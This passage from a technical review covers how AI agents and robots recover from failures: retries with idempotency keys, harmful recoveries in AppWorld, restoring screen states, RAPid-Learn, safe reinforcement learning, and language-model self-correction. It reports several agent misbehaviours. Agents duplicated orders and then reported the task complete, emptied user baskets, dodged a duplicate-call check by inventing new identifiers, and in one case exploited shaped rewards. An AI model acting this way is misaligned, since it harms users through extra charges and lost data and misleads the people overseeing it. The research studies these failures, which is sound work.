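So far, the agent has known that the order failed. If the request times out instead, the shop may never have received it, may still be processing it, or may have placed the order without the reply getting through. If the list of orders is slow to update, all three explanations are still possible even when the agent checks it and doesn't find the new order. The table, adapted from *RetryBench*, shows how many orders will exist in the end.

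| What the agent does next | The request failed | The request is still in progress | The order exists but isn't listed yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the request with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeats it with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Makes no further request | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without a key, a retry is justified only if the evidence shows that the first request has not succeeded and no longer can. Liu and colleagues therefore count an unprotected retry as a mistake even when it happens to produce only one order.

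Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, propose checking before every retry. After an unclear reply, their software waits and then runs a read-only check of whether the call took effect. If the check returns true, the software stops. If it returns false, the software repeats the call, with the same key where the service accepts one. If it returns unknown, the software checks again later, up to a limit. The check also has to cover details, such as the amount on an invoice.

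Checking whether an action took effect before retrying it works well if the request has finished. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services such as billing and email, and told them to carry out every action exactly once. When an action had taken effect but the request timed out, six leading models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18% of runs.

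When the request was still in progress, the six leading models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. They checked too early, found nothing and tried again. Li proves that checking can't fully solve this problem. Suppose an agent always completes a lost order within ten minutes, which requires repeating the request within that time. If the request is only delayed and takes an hour to arrive, every check during those ten minutes gives the same result as if it had been lost. The agent therefore repeats the request, and the shop eventually receives both.

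Waiting works if the agent knows the longest possible delay. When the delay was always 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got exactly one result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour produced exactly one result in 84% of runs, and the average run took about 50 simulated minutes. With idempotency keys available for every action, 92% of runs got exactly one result and the average run took less than a minute. None of the agents' 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate. Most of the remaining duplicates happened because the first request had no key.

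An unreliable way to check whether an action succeeded can lead to more duplicates than having no way to check. When a service had no list of past actions, leading models usually escalated to a simulated operator who knew what had happened, so they duplicated an action in only 13% of runs. When there was a list that updated immediately, they trusted it even when a request was still in progress, so they duplicated the action in 28%. Protective software can create the same false confidence. When one version sent the agent a message that it would check before any identical retry, GPT-6 Sol escalated less, and its duplicate rate for requests still in progress rose from 50% to 71%.

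In 90% of runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so the user would have had little reason to look for a second charge.

### How often recovery causes harm in AppWorld

Those studies injected faults, but in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov examined what agents did after errors in their own code. From recorded AppWorld runs, they collected 1,917 failed code blocks that looked like partial executions. They then randomly sampled 100 from models released before 2025 and 100 from models released in 2025 or 2026.

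They re-ran the recorded code for all 200 episodes and saved copies of the databases before and after the failed block and at the end of the run. Comparing the first two copies confirmed a partial execution in 145 episodes. In 51 others, the saved data showed no trace of the earlier calls, and the copying failed in the other four. Comparing the second and third copies showed what the agent changed afterwards. They counted a change as harmful if the user's task didn't allow it. For example, putting the wrong product in the basket wasn't harmful unless the agent bought it.

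Of the 145 confirmed cases, 143 had enough information to judge whether the recovery was harmful. It was harmful in 30 of these, and in all 30 the damage remained at the end of the run. The unweighted rate is 21%, but the sample over-represents newer models, which had a lower rate (12 of 82, compared with 18 of 61 for older ones). Weighting each group by its share of the original 1,917 episodes gives an estimate of 24.6%, with a 95% interval of 15.6% to 34.4%.

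Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries repeated an effect, such as adding another copy of an item. Four destroyed something unrelated to the task, for example by emptying a basket the user had filled earlier. The other six made other wrong changes, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for or saving the text of a message as an address.

Two language models labelled each episode separately and agreed on whether the agent had done harm in 169 of the 200. One of the researchers reviewed the disagreements and all the harmful cases. He also labelled 60 episodes on which the models agreed, without seeing their labels, and his labels matched theirs in 59.

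The estimate may not apply to current agents. Only nine of the 200 episodes used models from 2026, and 77 of the 143 judged cases came from a single set-up with gpt-oss-20b. The mix of harms also differed between models. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B mostly repeated effects, whereas gpt-oss-20b more often destroyed data or made wrong changes. Because gpt-oss-20b ran in only one set-up, this difference may be due to the set-up rather than the model.

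The shopping application accounted for 136 of the 145 confirmed cases, so the estimate is weak evidence about other work. Harm may be just as common elsewhere, since 20 of the 48 unconfirmed episodes that could be judged were also harmful. Most of those involved files, email or payments, which the saved data only partly covered. The study also has no comparison with similar runs that didn't fail, so some wrong orders may have been planning mistakes the agent would have made anyway.

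### Why blocking repeated calls isn't enough

Most of the harm was duplication, so an obvious safeguard is to check for repeated calls. Trofimov and Novikov tested a rule that raises an alarm when the next block of code calls the same function as a completed step in the failed block. The rule covers only functions that create or add something, and it ignores the details of the call.

They tested the rule on all 51 harmful recoveries in the sample, including those without a confirmed partial execution. It caught 21 of the 28 duplications (75%) but none of the other 23 cases, which involved destruction or wrong changes, so it caught only 41% of harmful recoveries overall. It couldn't have detected those 23, because an agent that empties the user's basket for the first time hasn't repeated anything. Among the newer models, where duplication was less common, the rule caught just 15% of harmful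 recoveries.

The model can also label each operation with an identifier. If it uses an identifier again, the software returns the stored result instead of repeating the action. Trofimov and Novikov tried this on 17 selected episodes, with gpt-oss-20b taking over after the failure. The model caused harm in six episodes without identifiers and five with them. When the software also rejected any attempt to change data without an identifier, the model caused harm in seven.

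The identifiers didn't detectably help because the model usually gave a repeated operation a new identifier. In another test, the researchers assigned the correct identifiers to the calls in the failed block. The software reported a conflict three times when the model repeated completed work, and each time the model avoided the conflict by using a new identifier. The pilot used only 17 episodes and one small model, so it could easily have failed to detect a moderate benefit.

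Li's agents reused their keys much more reliably, but they were generally stronger models, and they were retrying a single request rather than rewriting a block of code. How a key is described can also matter. In *RetryBench*, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the correct key and an invalid extra one. Luna retried with the correct key in 39 of 40 trials when the extra key was called an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra used the correct key every time.

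The harness could treat two calls as the same operation if their contents match, without relying on the model. Trofimov and Novikov checked how this would have handled the 132 harmful calls in the 30 harmful recoveries. Requiring every detail except login information to match would have caught 100 of them. Comparing only the details that identify the item and amount would have caught 118, partly because this catches copies of an address saved under different names. But it would also treat any two new addresses as the same.

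The harness would have blocked every harmful call in 14 to 18 of the 30 recoveries, depending on how strictly the contents had to match. It wouldn't have fully prevented any of the six wrong changes. These figures assume the agent wouldn't have changed a call's details after being blocked.

The same method would have blocked at least 250 calls that the task required, across 30 of the confirmed episodes. For example, if an agent empties the basket after a rejected order, it has to add the same product again before the next attempt. The second call looks identical to the first but isn't a duplicate, because the basket no longer contains the product. To tell the difference, the harness has to check the basket's current contents as well as the agent's earlier calls.

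### Returning to an earlier state on a computer

Some agents operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. If such an agent opens the wrong menu or changes the wrong setting, it may try to return to an earlier point and continue from there. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested whether agents can do this.

The researchers started with successful runs on Linux and Windows tasks and kept those that succeeded three more times when they replayed the same actions. At a chosen point in each run, they had the agent deliberately take one or more wrong steps. The agent then had a limited number of steps to return to that point, after which the software carried out the rest of the original actions. The restoration counted as a success if the restored screen had closely matched the original and the task succeeded.

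Replaying the remaining actions can reveal differences that a screenshot misses, such as a change to a hidden settings file. Comparing screenshots catches visible differences that could mislead the agent later. The test is strict, because a harmless visible difference also counts as a failure.

Agents rarely returned to the earlier point unless told to. EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained for computer use, did so less than 1% of the time on average. Its only instruction was to complete the original task, so it may have been able to return but tried to fix the mistake by continuing instead. Telling agents to return to a particular state raised success rates by about 18 percentage points on average. The more general models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, improved the most, but none succeeded every time.

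Bang and colleagues then added these restoration attempts to complete tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

| Agent | Without restoration | With restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |

The two agents that were worst at restoration completed fewer tasks when they attempted it. This is weak evidence, because there were only two runs per setting and the results varied widely between runs. But in the recorded runs, agents sometimes acted as if a failed attempt had worked, which suggests how restoration could make things worse.

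An agent needs to compare the restored state with the intended one before it continues, because a wrong click can change something else. In one run, the agent had to change a document's font. The font menu was open in the earlier state, but after the attempted restoration a terminal window covered it. The agent still scrolled down to find Times New Roman. In another run, the agent had to align text on a slide, and it clicked the alignment button without first selecting the text because the mouse pointer happened to be over the button.

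Returning to an earlier state did help when the software restored it exactly, so the benefit depends on getting back to the right state. On tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed, continuing from an earlier point worked better than starting again, especially when the agent had only a few attempts.

### A safer order of steps

The agent in the shop can apply these findings by treating recovery as a new task that starts from the current state. Trofimov and Novikov recommend limiting what a recovery may change and comparing the result with the user's request, but they didn't test either measure. The procedure below combines their advice with the conditions for a safe retry.

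1. **Read the current state.** The agent looks at the basket, the address book and the list of orders. If the order request timed out, an empty list isn't enough. The agent needs a valid key, a known time limit that has passed, or confirmation from the shop that the request failed and can't take effect later. Without any of these, it should escalate.

2. **List what took effect.** The agent compares the current state with what was there before the block ran. Suppose the basket holds a lamp and a chair, and the user had added the chair last week. The failed block added the lamp and the address, but the chair belongs to the user. If the agent has no earlier record, it should treat anything it can't account for as the user's.

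3. **Choose whether to undo or continue.** The user still wants the lamp, so the agent should keep the lamp and the address and continue. If the user had cancelled the purchase, the agent would remove those two things and leave the chair alone.

4. **Limit the changes.** The agent places the order without repeating the first two calls, using the original key if it is retrying the same request. If the shop can only order everything in the basket, going ahead would also buy the chair. The agent then needs a way to set the chair aside and put it back, or the user's permission to remove it. It shouldn't empty the basket or switch off a protection to get past the error.

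5. **Verify the result.** The agent checks that there is one new order, for one lamp, to the right address. It also checks that the chair is back in the basket and that the address book has no extra copies.

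## Learning a recovery policy by trial and error

The agent will get past one failed order by reading the current state and finishing only the missing work. But if the shop has permanently added a confirmation step, the same code will fail on every later order. The agent then needs a recovery policy for this failure, and if nobody can give it one, it has to try actions until it finds some that work.

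### Practising only the part that fails

*RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) combines a planner with a reinforcement learner so that an agent can learn to recover from an unexpected outcome without relearning its whole task. All of the method's steps are explicit, so it is a good example to follow in full, although newer systems use much larger models.

In a 12 × 12 grid modelled on the game Minecraft, an agent has to make a pogo stick. It breaks trees into logs, cuts logs into planks and planks into sticks, makes a tap, uses the tap to draw rubber from a tree, and assembles the pogo stick at a crafting table. A planner works out this sequence from a list of each action's preconditions and effects. The agent always succeeds until something changes.

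The experimenters then change the rules. In the hardest version, ordinary trees stop giving rubber. A new rubber tree appears, and the agent can draw rubber only after placing the tap next to it and standing in front of the tap. The agent gets a new action for placing the tap, but no description of what the action does. The planner also has no way to represent "standing in front of the tap", so it can't plan its way out. The agent proceeds as follows:

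1. It carries out its plan and checks after each action that the known effects are true. When it tries to draw rubber and has no rubber afterwards, it has reached an impasse.
2. It looks for a stored solution to a failure of that action. The first time, there isn't one.
3. It works out the states from which the plan could resume.
4. It trains a reinforcement learner to reach one of those states. For each attempt, the world starts afresh, the planner takes the agent to the point of failure, and the learner then has up to 300 steps. Training normally ends when the learner succeeds reliably.
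5. It stores the learned policy under the failed action, runs it, and returns to the plan. The next time that action fails, it runs the stored policy straight away.

To find the states in step 3, the agent works backwards through the plan, much as in goal regression. It accepts any state where the failed action's effects are true. It also accepts any state where the effects of a later action are true, if that action depended on the failed one. This lets it discover shortcuts. For example, in another of the changes, breaking a tree no longer gives logs, but a new action scrapes planks directly off the trunk. An agent with planks can continue the plan without getting a log.

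The learner's reward for each step is:

- +1000 if it reaches one of these states and the planner can find a plan from there to the goal
- −350 if it reaches one of these states but no such plan exists
- −1 otherwise

The first two outcomes end the attempt. The penalty of 350 applies when the agent gets past the impasse but can no longer complete the task. For example, it may waste wood on extra sticks and have too little left to make the pogo stick. Damage that doesn't affect the plan has no effect on the reward.

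The paper's formula for the dead-end penalty has a sign error. It gives the penalty as −φ₂, but φ₂ is already set to −350, so reaching a dead end would produce a reward of +350. The text describes a negative reward, so the intended value is clearly −350.

Before discounting, an agent that solves the problem on its 20th step scores 1,000 − 19 = 981. One that wanders for all 300 steps scores −300, and one that reaches a dead end on its 20th step scores −369. If the penalty for a dead end were only 10, an agent that hadn't found a solution would score better by ruining its materials early than by continuing to search.

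### Where the learner looks first

An agent that moves at random will rarely place the tap and then draw rubber from the right square. RAPid-Learn therefore assumes that whatever is new caused the impasse and is worth trying. The planner starts some attempts by walking the agent to a new object, such as the rubber tree. The share of these attempts starts at 30% and falls to 5%. The learner favours new actions and the action that failed in a similar share of moves. Retrying the failed action makes sense because the agent must still draw rubber once the tap is in place.

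Goel and colleagues tried two ways of favouring these actions. One halves the probability of every other action and gives the favoured ones what this frees up. If the favoured actions had a combined probability of 20%, they now have 60%. The other method adds a bonus to the score of each favoured action a:

c √(ln t / N(a))

Here t is the current time step, N(a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a, and c is a small constant. The bonus is largest for the favoured actions that the agent has tried least. Actions that are not favoured lose the same quantity.

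Both methods depend on the agent recognising which objects and actions are new. They would help little if the plan failed because something had disappeared.

### How quickly it adapted

Goel and colleagues compared RAPid-Learn with two reinforcement learners that had mastered the whole task before the change and continued training after it. *Policy reuse* started from the old policy, and *actor-critic transfer* also kept the old estimates of how good each state was. Each table cell gives the average number of steps needed to adapt and the success rate after adapting.

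| Change | RAPid-Learn with the bonus | RAPid-Learn with plain random exploration | Actor-critic transfer | Policy reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber tree, tap must be placed | 28,500; 95% | 37,300; 91% | Did not converge | Did not converge |
| Trees need an axe and the crafting table is on fire, tools supplied | 4,020; 97% | 6,930; 98% | 176,000; 93% | 808,000; 92% |
| Trees need an axe, which the agent must find | 2,350; 95% | 1,490; 84% | 98,000; 90% | 557,000; 92% |
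| Crafting table on fire, agent must find water | 8,610; 98% | 5,120; 98% | 167,000; 90% | 790,000; 94% |
| Planks only by scraping | 6,820; 86% | 1,720; 96% | 68,600; 93% | 193,000; 94% |

RAPid-Learn adapted much faster than the other learners, which needed at least ten times as many steps whenever they adapted at all. Its advantage in final success was less consistent. When the agent had to find an axe or scrape planks, both transfer methods ended up more reliable than two of the three RAPid-Learn versions. Goel and colleagues report that their best version had a significantly higher success rate than the transfer methods on every change where those methods converged, except scraping planks. But they picked the best version separately for each change after seeing the results, which favours their method.

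The speed seems to come mainly from practising only the missing part, since RAPid-Learn was fast even with plain random exploration. With a bonus for favouring new actions, the agent took longer to adapt to three of the five changes. It was faster on the rubber tree, but the standard deviation there was 21,500 steps, so the difference could be due to chance. Guidance mattered more when Goel and colleagues removed the built-in actions for walking to a named object. Plain exploration then never solved the version where the agent had to find water.

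RAPid-Learn also has more information than the other learners in the comparison, because its planner has a written description of the original task. To compensate, the researchers gave the other learners extra rewards for useful intermediate steps during their original training. In an early version, a learner exploited these rewards by repeatedly turning away from a tree and approaching it again.

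One recovery can also lead to another failure. After the agent learned to get rubber from the rubber tree, its plan was to break a tree for wood, but the rubber tree was unbreakable. The agent reached a second impasse and had to learn a way past that too.

Goel and colleagues tested the method in a deterministic grid where the agent could observe everything relevant and the goal never changed. They expect it to extend to chance events and hidden facts, but they didn't test this. The method starts learning only when a change blocks the plan, so it would miss a new shortcut or a change that made the plan slower. If the planner can't find a plan, the agent has no failed action to practise.

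### Correcting the model and practising inside it

RAPid-Learn doesn't correct the planner's description of the world, so the next plan again includes the old way of drawing rubber, and the agent uses its stored policy only after that action fails. The failure does almost no harm in a grid, but in a shop it may leave the action partly completed. Molineaux and Aha's FoolMeTwice avoids this problem by adding the event it has learned to its planning model.

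A reinforcement learner can also correct its model of the world and then practise with it. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes WorldCloner, a system that learns rules about its world. Each rule gives a range of situations, an action, and the change the action causes. For example, if the agent is at a locked door with the yellow key and tries to unlock it, the door unlocks. When an observation contradicts a rule, WorldCloner narrows or deletes that rule and adds a new one, so it can correct the model after a single observation.

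Once the agent has mastered its task, it stops learning and only compares its rules' predictions with what happens. If the same rule fails twice in a row, or predictions keep failing in the same state, the agent concludes that the world has changed and starts learning again. It then trains its policy on 60% real experience and 40% experience simulated with the corrected rules.

Suppose only a blue key opens the door now. In the simulated experience, the agent repeatedly reaches the door with the yellow key, but the door never opens. The estimated value of going there falls, so the agent explores elsewhere and eventually tries the blue key. Simulation then helps it learn the new route more quickly. But the corrected model cannot predict that the blue key will work before the agent tries it, and using more than 40% simulated experience prevented the agent from fully recovering its performance.

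Balloch and colleagues compared WorldCloner with two systems that never stopped learning. *PPO* is a standard reinforcement learning method that uses no world model. *DreamerV2* learns a world model with a neural network and trains its policy only on simulated experience. The table shows how many steps in the real 8 × 8 grid each system needed to adapt, averaged over three runs.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
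|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes safe, opening a shortcut | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
| Safe lava becomes deadly, closing a shortcut | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

Practising in a model reduced how much real experience the agents needed. After the key changed, DreamerV2 needed little more than half as many real steps as WorldCloner, but it updated its policy more than 200 times as often. The better choice therefore depends on whether real steps or computing time is more limited.

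### Detecting a change or learning all the time

PPO and DreamerV2 had no way to detect novelty, so they used *continual learning*, adapting all the time in case the world was changing. This avoids the risk that a detector misses a change and the agent never starts to adapt. But Balloch and colleagues point out that such a learner may never settle on a policy, and that new experience can overwrite older knowledge that is still correct. An agent with a detector saves computation and leaves a working policy alone until it has evidence against that policy.

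The experiment can't show which approach is better. WorldCloner differs from PPO in having a world model as well as a detector, and from DreamerV2 in the kind of model it uses. To measure what detection adds, the researchers would have needed to run WorldCloner with its learning switched on throughout.

The safe-lava test reveals a weakness in both approaches. The old, longer route still worked, so nothing contradicted the agent's predictions. DreamerV2's model kept predicting that lava was deadly, so its policy kept avoiding lava and, even after 2.5 million steps, never collected the evidence that would have corrected the model. WorldCloner and PPO found the shortcut only because their policies varied a little, and both took more than 25,000 steps to react. Anderson and colleagues' Q-learner had the same trouble with the square that began to carry a reward. To discover improvements, an agent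 has to spend some of its time testing actions it predicts will be bad, which is a problem if they really are deadly.

An agent that learns in one continuous run can fail even when its environment doesn't change. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) tested this kind of learning on a simulated task where the agent has to catch a ball in a cup. Once the agent caught the ball, it kept it there and collected the maximum reward, so it got no more practice at catching. When the researchers started it with the ball below the cup, it couldn't catch it.

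### Learning to put things back

The usual remedy is to restart the task after each attempt, as RAPid-Learn does. With at most 300 learning steps per attempt, 28,500 steps amount to at least 95 restarts. Restarts are instant in a simulator, but a person has to reset a robot's workspace by hand, and a shop can't be restarted at all.

Eysenbach and colleagues had the agent learn two policies. A *forward policy* attempts the task, and a *reset policy* returns the world to roughly its starting state. The agent alternates between them so that it can keep practising the task.

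The reset policy also acts as a safety check. It has its own value function, Q_reset(s, a), which estimates how well it could restore the starting state after action a. The agent takes an action proposed by the forward policy only if

Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

and otherwise hands control to the reset policy. If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, this value is the probability that the agent can get back. As the reset policy improves, more actions pass the test and the agent can explore further. A person has to step in only if several reset attempts in a row have failed.

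Eysenbach and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation. In a small grid, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. In a task where a robot pushes a puck, the agent learned somewhat more slowly than with ordinary training but eventually did as well, with half the manual resets. A running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets as with ordinary training and ended with a higher reward, probably because it spent less time stuck at the bottom of the cliff.

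The method needs at least one successful outcome that the agent can undo. When two goals were equally good, the agent learned to choose the reversible one, which is usually what a designer would want. But if the task is to place a non-refundable order, a strict reset policy would block the only action that completes the task.

### Separate policies for the task and for danger

Often a robot only needs to get away from danger, not return to the start. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained one policy to do the task and another to keep the robot within its limits. Here "recovery" begins when the robot predicts that it is about to break a limit, before anything has gone wrong.

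The prediction comes from a learned estimate of risk:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

The value c is 1 if the current state violates a limit and 0 otherwise. E is the average over what could happen next, and γ gives less weight to later violations. If the risk of the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

With a single policy, the designer would have to decide how much reward to subtract for a collision, and methods that did this were fairly sensitive to the amount. Separate policies avoid this choice but create another problem. Suppose the task policy proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy steers away. If the task policy learned from the steering action, which it never proposed, it would keep proposing to drive into the wall. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore trained the task policy as if its own proposed action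 had produced the result. Without this correction, the agent rarely completed its tasks.

The agent also needs examples of violations before it starts. The researchers produced these on purpose, for instance by driving the agent at the nearest obstacle. Without this preparation, the method did much worse. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times higher than the next-best method's in six simulated settings, and three times higher on a surgical robot that had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. The robot test had only three runs per method.

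In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened, so the robot had detected the danger but couldn't escape it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest using the risk estimate to call a person instead when a good recovery policy is hard to learn. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) also uses a separate recovery policy, which the robot learns before it begins practising the task. A world model predicts failures that would need a person to step in, such as spilled water or broken glass.

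### Robots trained on their own failures

Many newer robots run on a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Researchers usually train these models on successful demonstrations. *Failing Forward* (2026) notes that researchers typically discard failed attempts, although these contain information about unsafe actions and how to recover from them.

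In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence trained a model on demonstrations, on its own successful and failed attempts, and on corrections by people who took control of the robot when it made a mistake. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for each step, 0 for finishing successfully and a large negative number for finishing in failure. A second network learns to predict the total future reward, which on a successful run is minus the number of steps remaining.

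The change in this prediction shows which actions helped. Suppose the network predicts 100 more steps. If it predicts 70 after the robot has taken 10, those 10 steps achieved as much as 30 normally would, and their *advantage* is 100 − 10 − 70 = 20. If the robot instead drops a cup during those 10 steps and the prediction rises to 130, the advantage is 100 − 10 − 130 = −40. The researchers label each action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. The model trains on both kinds of action, with the label as part of its input, and receives the positive label when the robot is in use. It can therefore learn from a failed attempt without imitating the mistakes.

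The full method more than doubled the robots' successful completions per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved their failure rate. Amin and colleagues also had one robot make espresso for 13 hours. They treat every human correction as positive, but acknowledge that people intervene inconsistently and can't use corrections to teach subtler things, such as speed. Corrections mostly fixed large mistakes. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the same training method to humanoid robots in shops.

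This approach uses one model for both the task and the recovery. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two again, because retrying the task often leaves the obstruction in place. For example, if a ring has caught on the tip of a peg, the robot has to push that ring down before stacking the next one.

The system begins in a simulated copy of the robot's workstation, where a coding agent attempts the task, diagnoses failures and develops recovery skills without breaking anything. On the real robot, a vision-language model monitors the task policy. When it detects a failure, it outputs a recovery instruction, such as "push the stuck ring down", and the recovery policy carries this out if it has learned that skill. The model then compares the scene with the starting images to determine whether the robot can try the task again. If no learned skill applies or the recovery attempt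 fails, a person demonstrates the recovery.

The task policy learns from successful attempts and human demonstrations of the task. The recovery policy learns from human recoveries and from robot recoveries that the monitor has approved. Unlike Amin and colleagues, the team excludes failed attempts from training.

Liu and colleagues tested four tasks, including packing a pencil box and stacking rings, with 20 trials per task for each version of the system. The original task policy succeeded in 23.8% of trials. After further training on the collected experience, it succeeded in 77.5%, and adding the recovery policy raised this to 87.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from improving the task policy. The gain from the recovery policy, from 62 to 70 successes out of 80, could be partly due to chance. The recovery policy helped most with the rings and the pencil box, where one misplaced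 object blocks everything that follows.

On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people had to take over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of training and in none of seven in the fourth. *Failing Forward* objects that human correction needs constant supervision and doesn't scale, but this result suggests the need for human help can shrink with training. Seven episodes is a very small sample, though, and a robot that still needed help in a third of episodes would have about a 6% chance of getting through seven without any. In a later 14-minute session with four workstations, people were in control for 11% of the total time.

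Other teams try to do without human demonstrations of recovery. *FailSafe* (2025) describes software that causes failures on purpose, searches for corrective movements, and keeps only those that pass a check. Reversing the error isn't enough, because the gripper could hit the object on its way back. *ReCoVLA* (2026) comes closest to RAPid-Learn's stored solutions. Its robot learns one recovery policy for each category of failure in simulation, and a vision-language model chooses among them on the physical robot. If a failure doesn't belong to a category from training, the robot doesn't attempt a recovery.

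Recova's robots can add new categories, but what they learn depends on the monitor's accuracy. If the monitor classifies a jammed ring as cleared, the failed recovery enters the training data as a good example.

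## How language-model agents learn from their own failures

Recova's robots learn by retraining, but an agent built on a language model can also keep lessons as text. Suppose the agent in the shop has learned that every order now needs a separate confirmation call. It can keep this lesson in its current context, in a memory for later tasks, or in the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts.

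### Three places to keep a lesson

The *context* is all the text the model reads before choosing its next action. It contains the failed order, the error message and the agent's own comments, so the agent can use the lesson for the rest of the task. The agent loses the lesson when the task ends, or sooner if the harness cuts old text to make room. A lesson can also become outdated during a task. If the agent notes that the card has expired and the user then adds a new one, the note is wrong but the agent still reads it.

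A *memory* is text that the harness saves outside the model and copies into the context of later tasks. Here it might contain the instruction "after placing an order, call the confirmation function". Some systems supply such lessons at the start of a task, and others only after a matching failure. When the shop changes its ordering process again, the lesson becomes outdated, but nothing in its text shows this. The system therefore needs a rule for removing it, as FoolMeTwice had for its learned events.

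If training puts the lesson into the weights, the model becomes more likely to make the confirmation call without reading a reminder. The change can affect every later task, including orders in shops that have no confirmation step. A lesson in the weights is also the hardest kind to correct, because nobody can find and delete the relevant line, so someone has to train the model again.

### Correcting an answer without new information

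All three methods require the agent to identify what it did wrong. In *Reflexion*, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, the agent does this in writing. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) describes how the agent writes a reflection after a failed attempt, stores it, and uses it to change its behaviour on later attempts. The agent therefore already knows that something went wrong when it starts to reflect.

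In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues found that models often failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that reconsidering could make their answers worse. Some earlier successes had depended on using an answer key to have models revise only their wrong answers, which kept them from changing right answers to wrong ones. Finding a mistake also seems to be harder than fixing it, since Tyen and colleagues reported in 2024 that models had trouble locating errors in their own reasoning.

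Researchers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to check and correct their own answers, so the 2023 finding may not hold for current models. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 models answer questions and then reconsider their answers without new information. The tests covered reading comprehension, school arithmetic, and inferring causes from correlations. Reconsidering lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of the 28 for reading comprehension.

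Whether a second look helps depends on how many answers were right to begin with:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

A is the share of answers that are initially right, R is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and H is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Two of Zhang's results show how much A matters.

| Model and test | Right at first (A) | Repaired (R) | Spoiled (H) | Change in accuracy |
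|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. The larger model still lost accuracy because it had 8.4 times as many right answers as wrong ones. To gain accuracy, it needed to correct wrong answers at more than 8.4 times the rate at which it changed right ones to wrong, but it corrected them at only 6.4 times that rate.

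Telling a model more firmly to change its answer didn't help. Zhang tried five instructions with 11 models on the reading test, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral instruction lowered it least, and more forceful ones led models to replace right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse.

Another approach is to revise only when a selector predicts from the first answer, using signs such as the model's confidence, that a revision is worthwhile. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading test, always revising lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but selective revision raised it to 86.0%. On the causal test, always revising raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, whereas selective revision left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats the results for selective revision as exploratory, because the surviving records don't establish that every selector's test data was independent of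 the data used to build it.

Revision works better when the model can check its answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) includes a logic puzzle in which the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long formula. These values are much easier to check than to find. After a second look, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The five models tested changed a right answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the puzzles, compared with up to 13.25% of questions in a general reasoning test.

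A model without a clear way to check its answer may simply replace it. In Codenames, a game where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved, so the drop may be specific to that model and game. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with other ways of using the same amount of computation, such as answering several times and taking the most common answer.

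Stronger models probably gain less from reviewing their own answers, because they have fewer mistakes to fix and the remaining ones may be harder. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Yin Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length gained little from extra correction methods, which also took a lot of time. In Stav and colleagues' main results, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gained only 1.4 points on open-ended reasoning questions, from 80.9% to 82.3%.

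These tests used questions and games. An agent in a shop is usually better off because it can get new information. It can look up the order and compare it with the user's request, which is more like checking the logic puzzle than rethinking an answer. It still has to make that comparison and decide which lessons from it are worth keeping.

### Showing a lesson only after a matching failure

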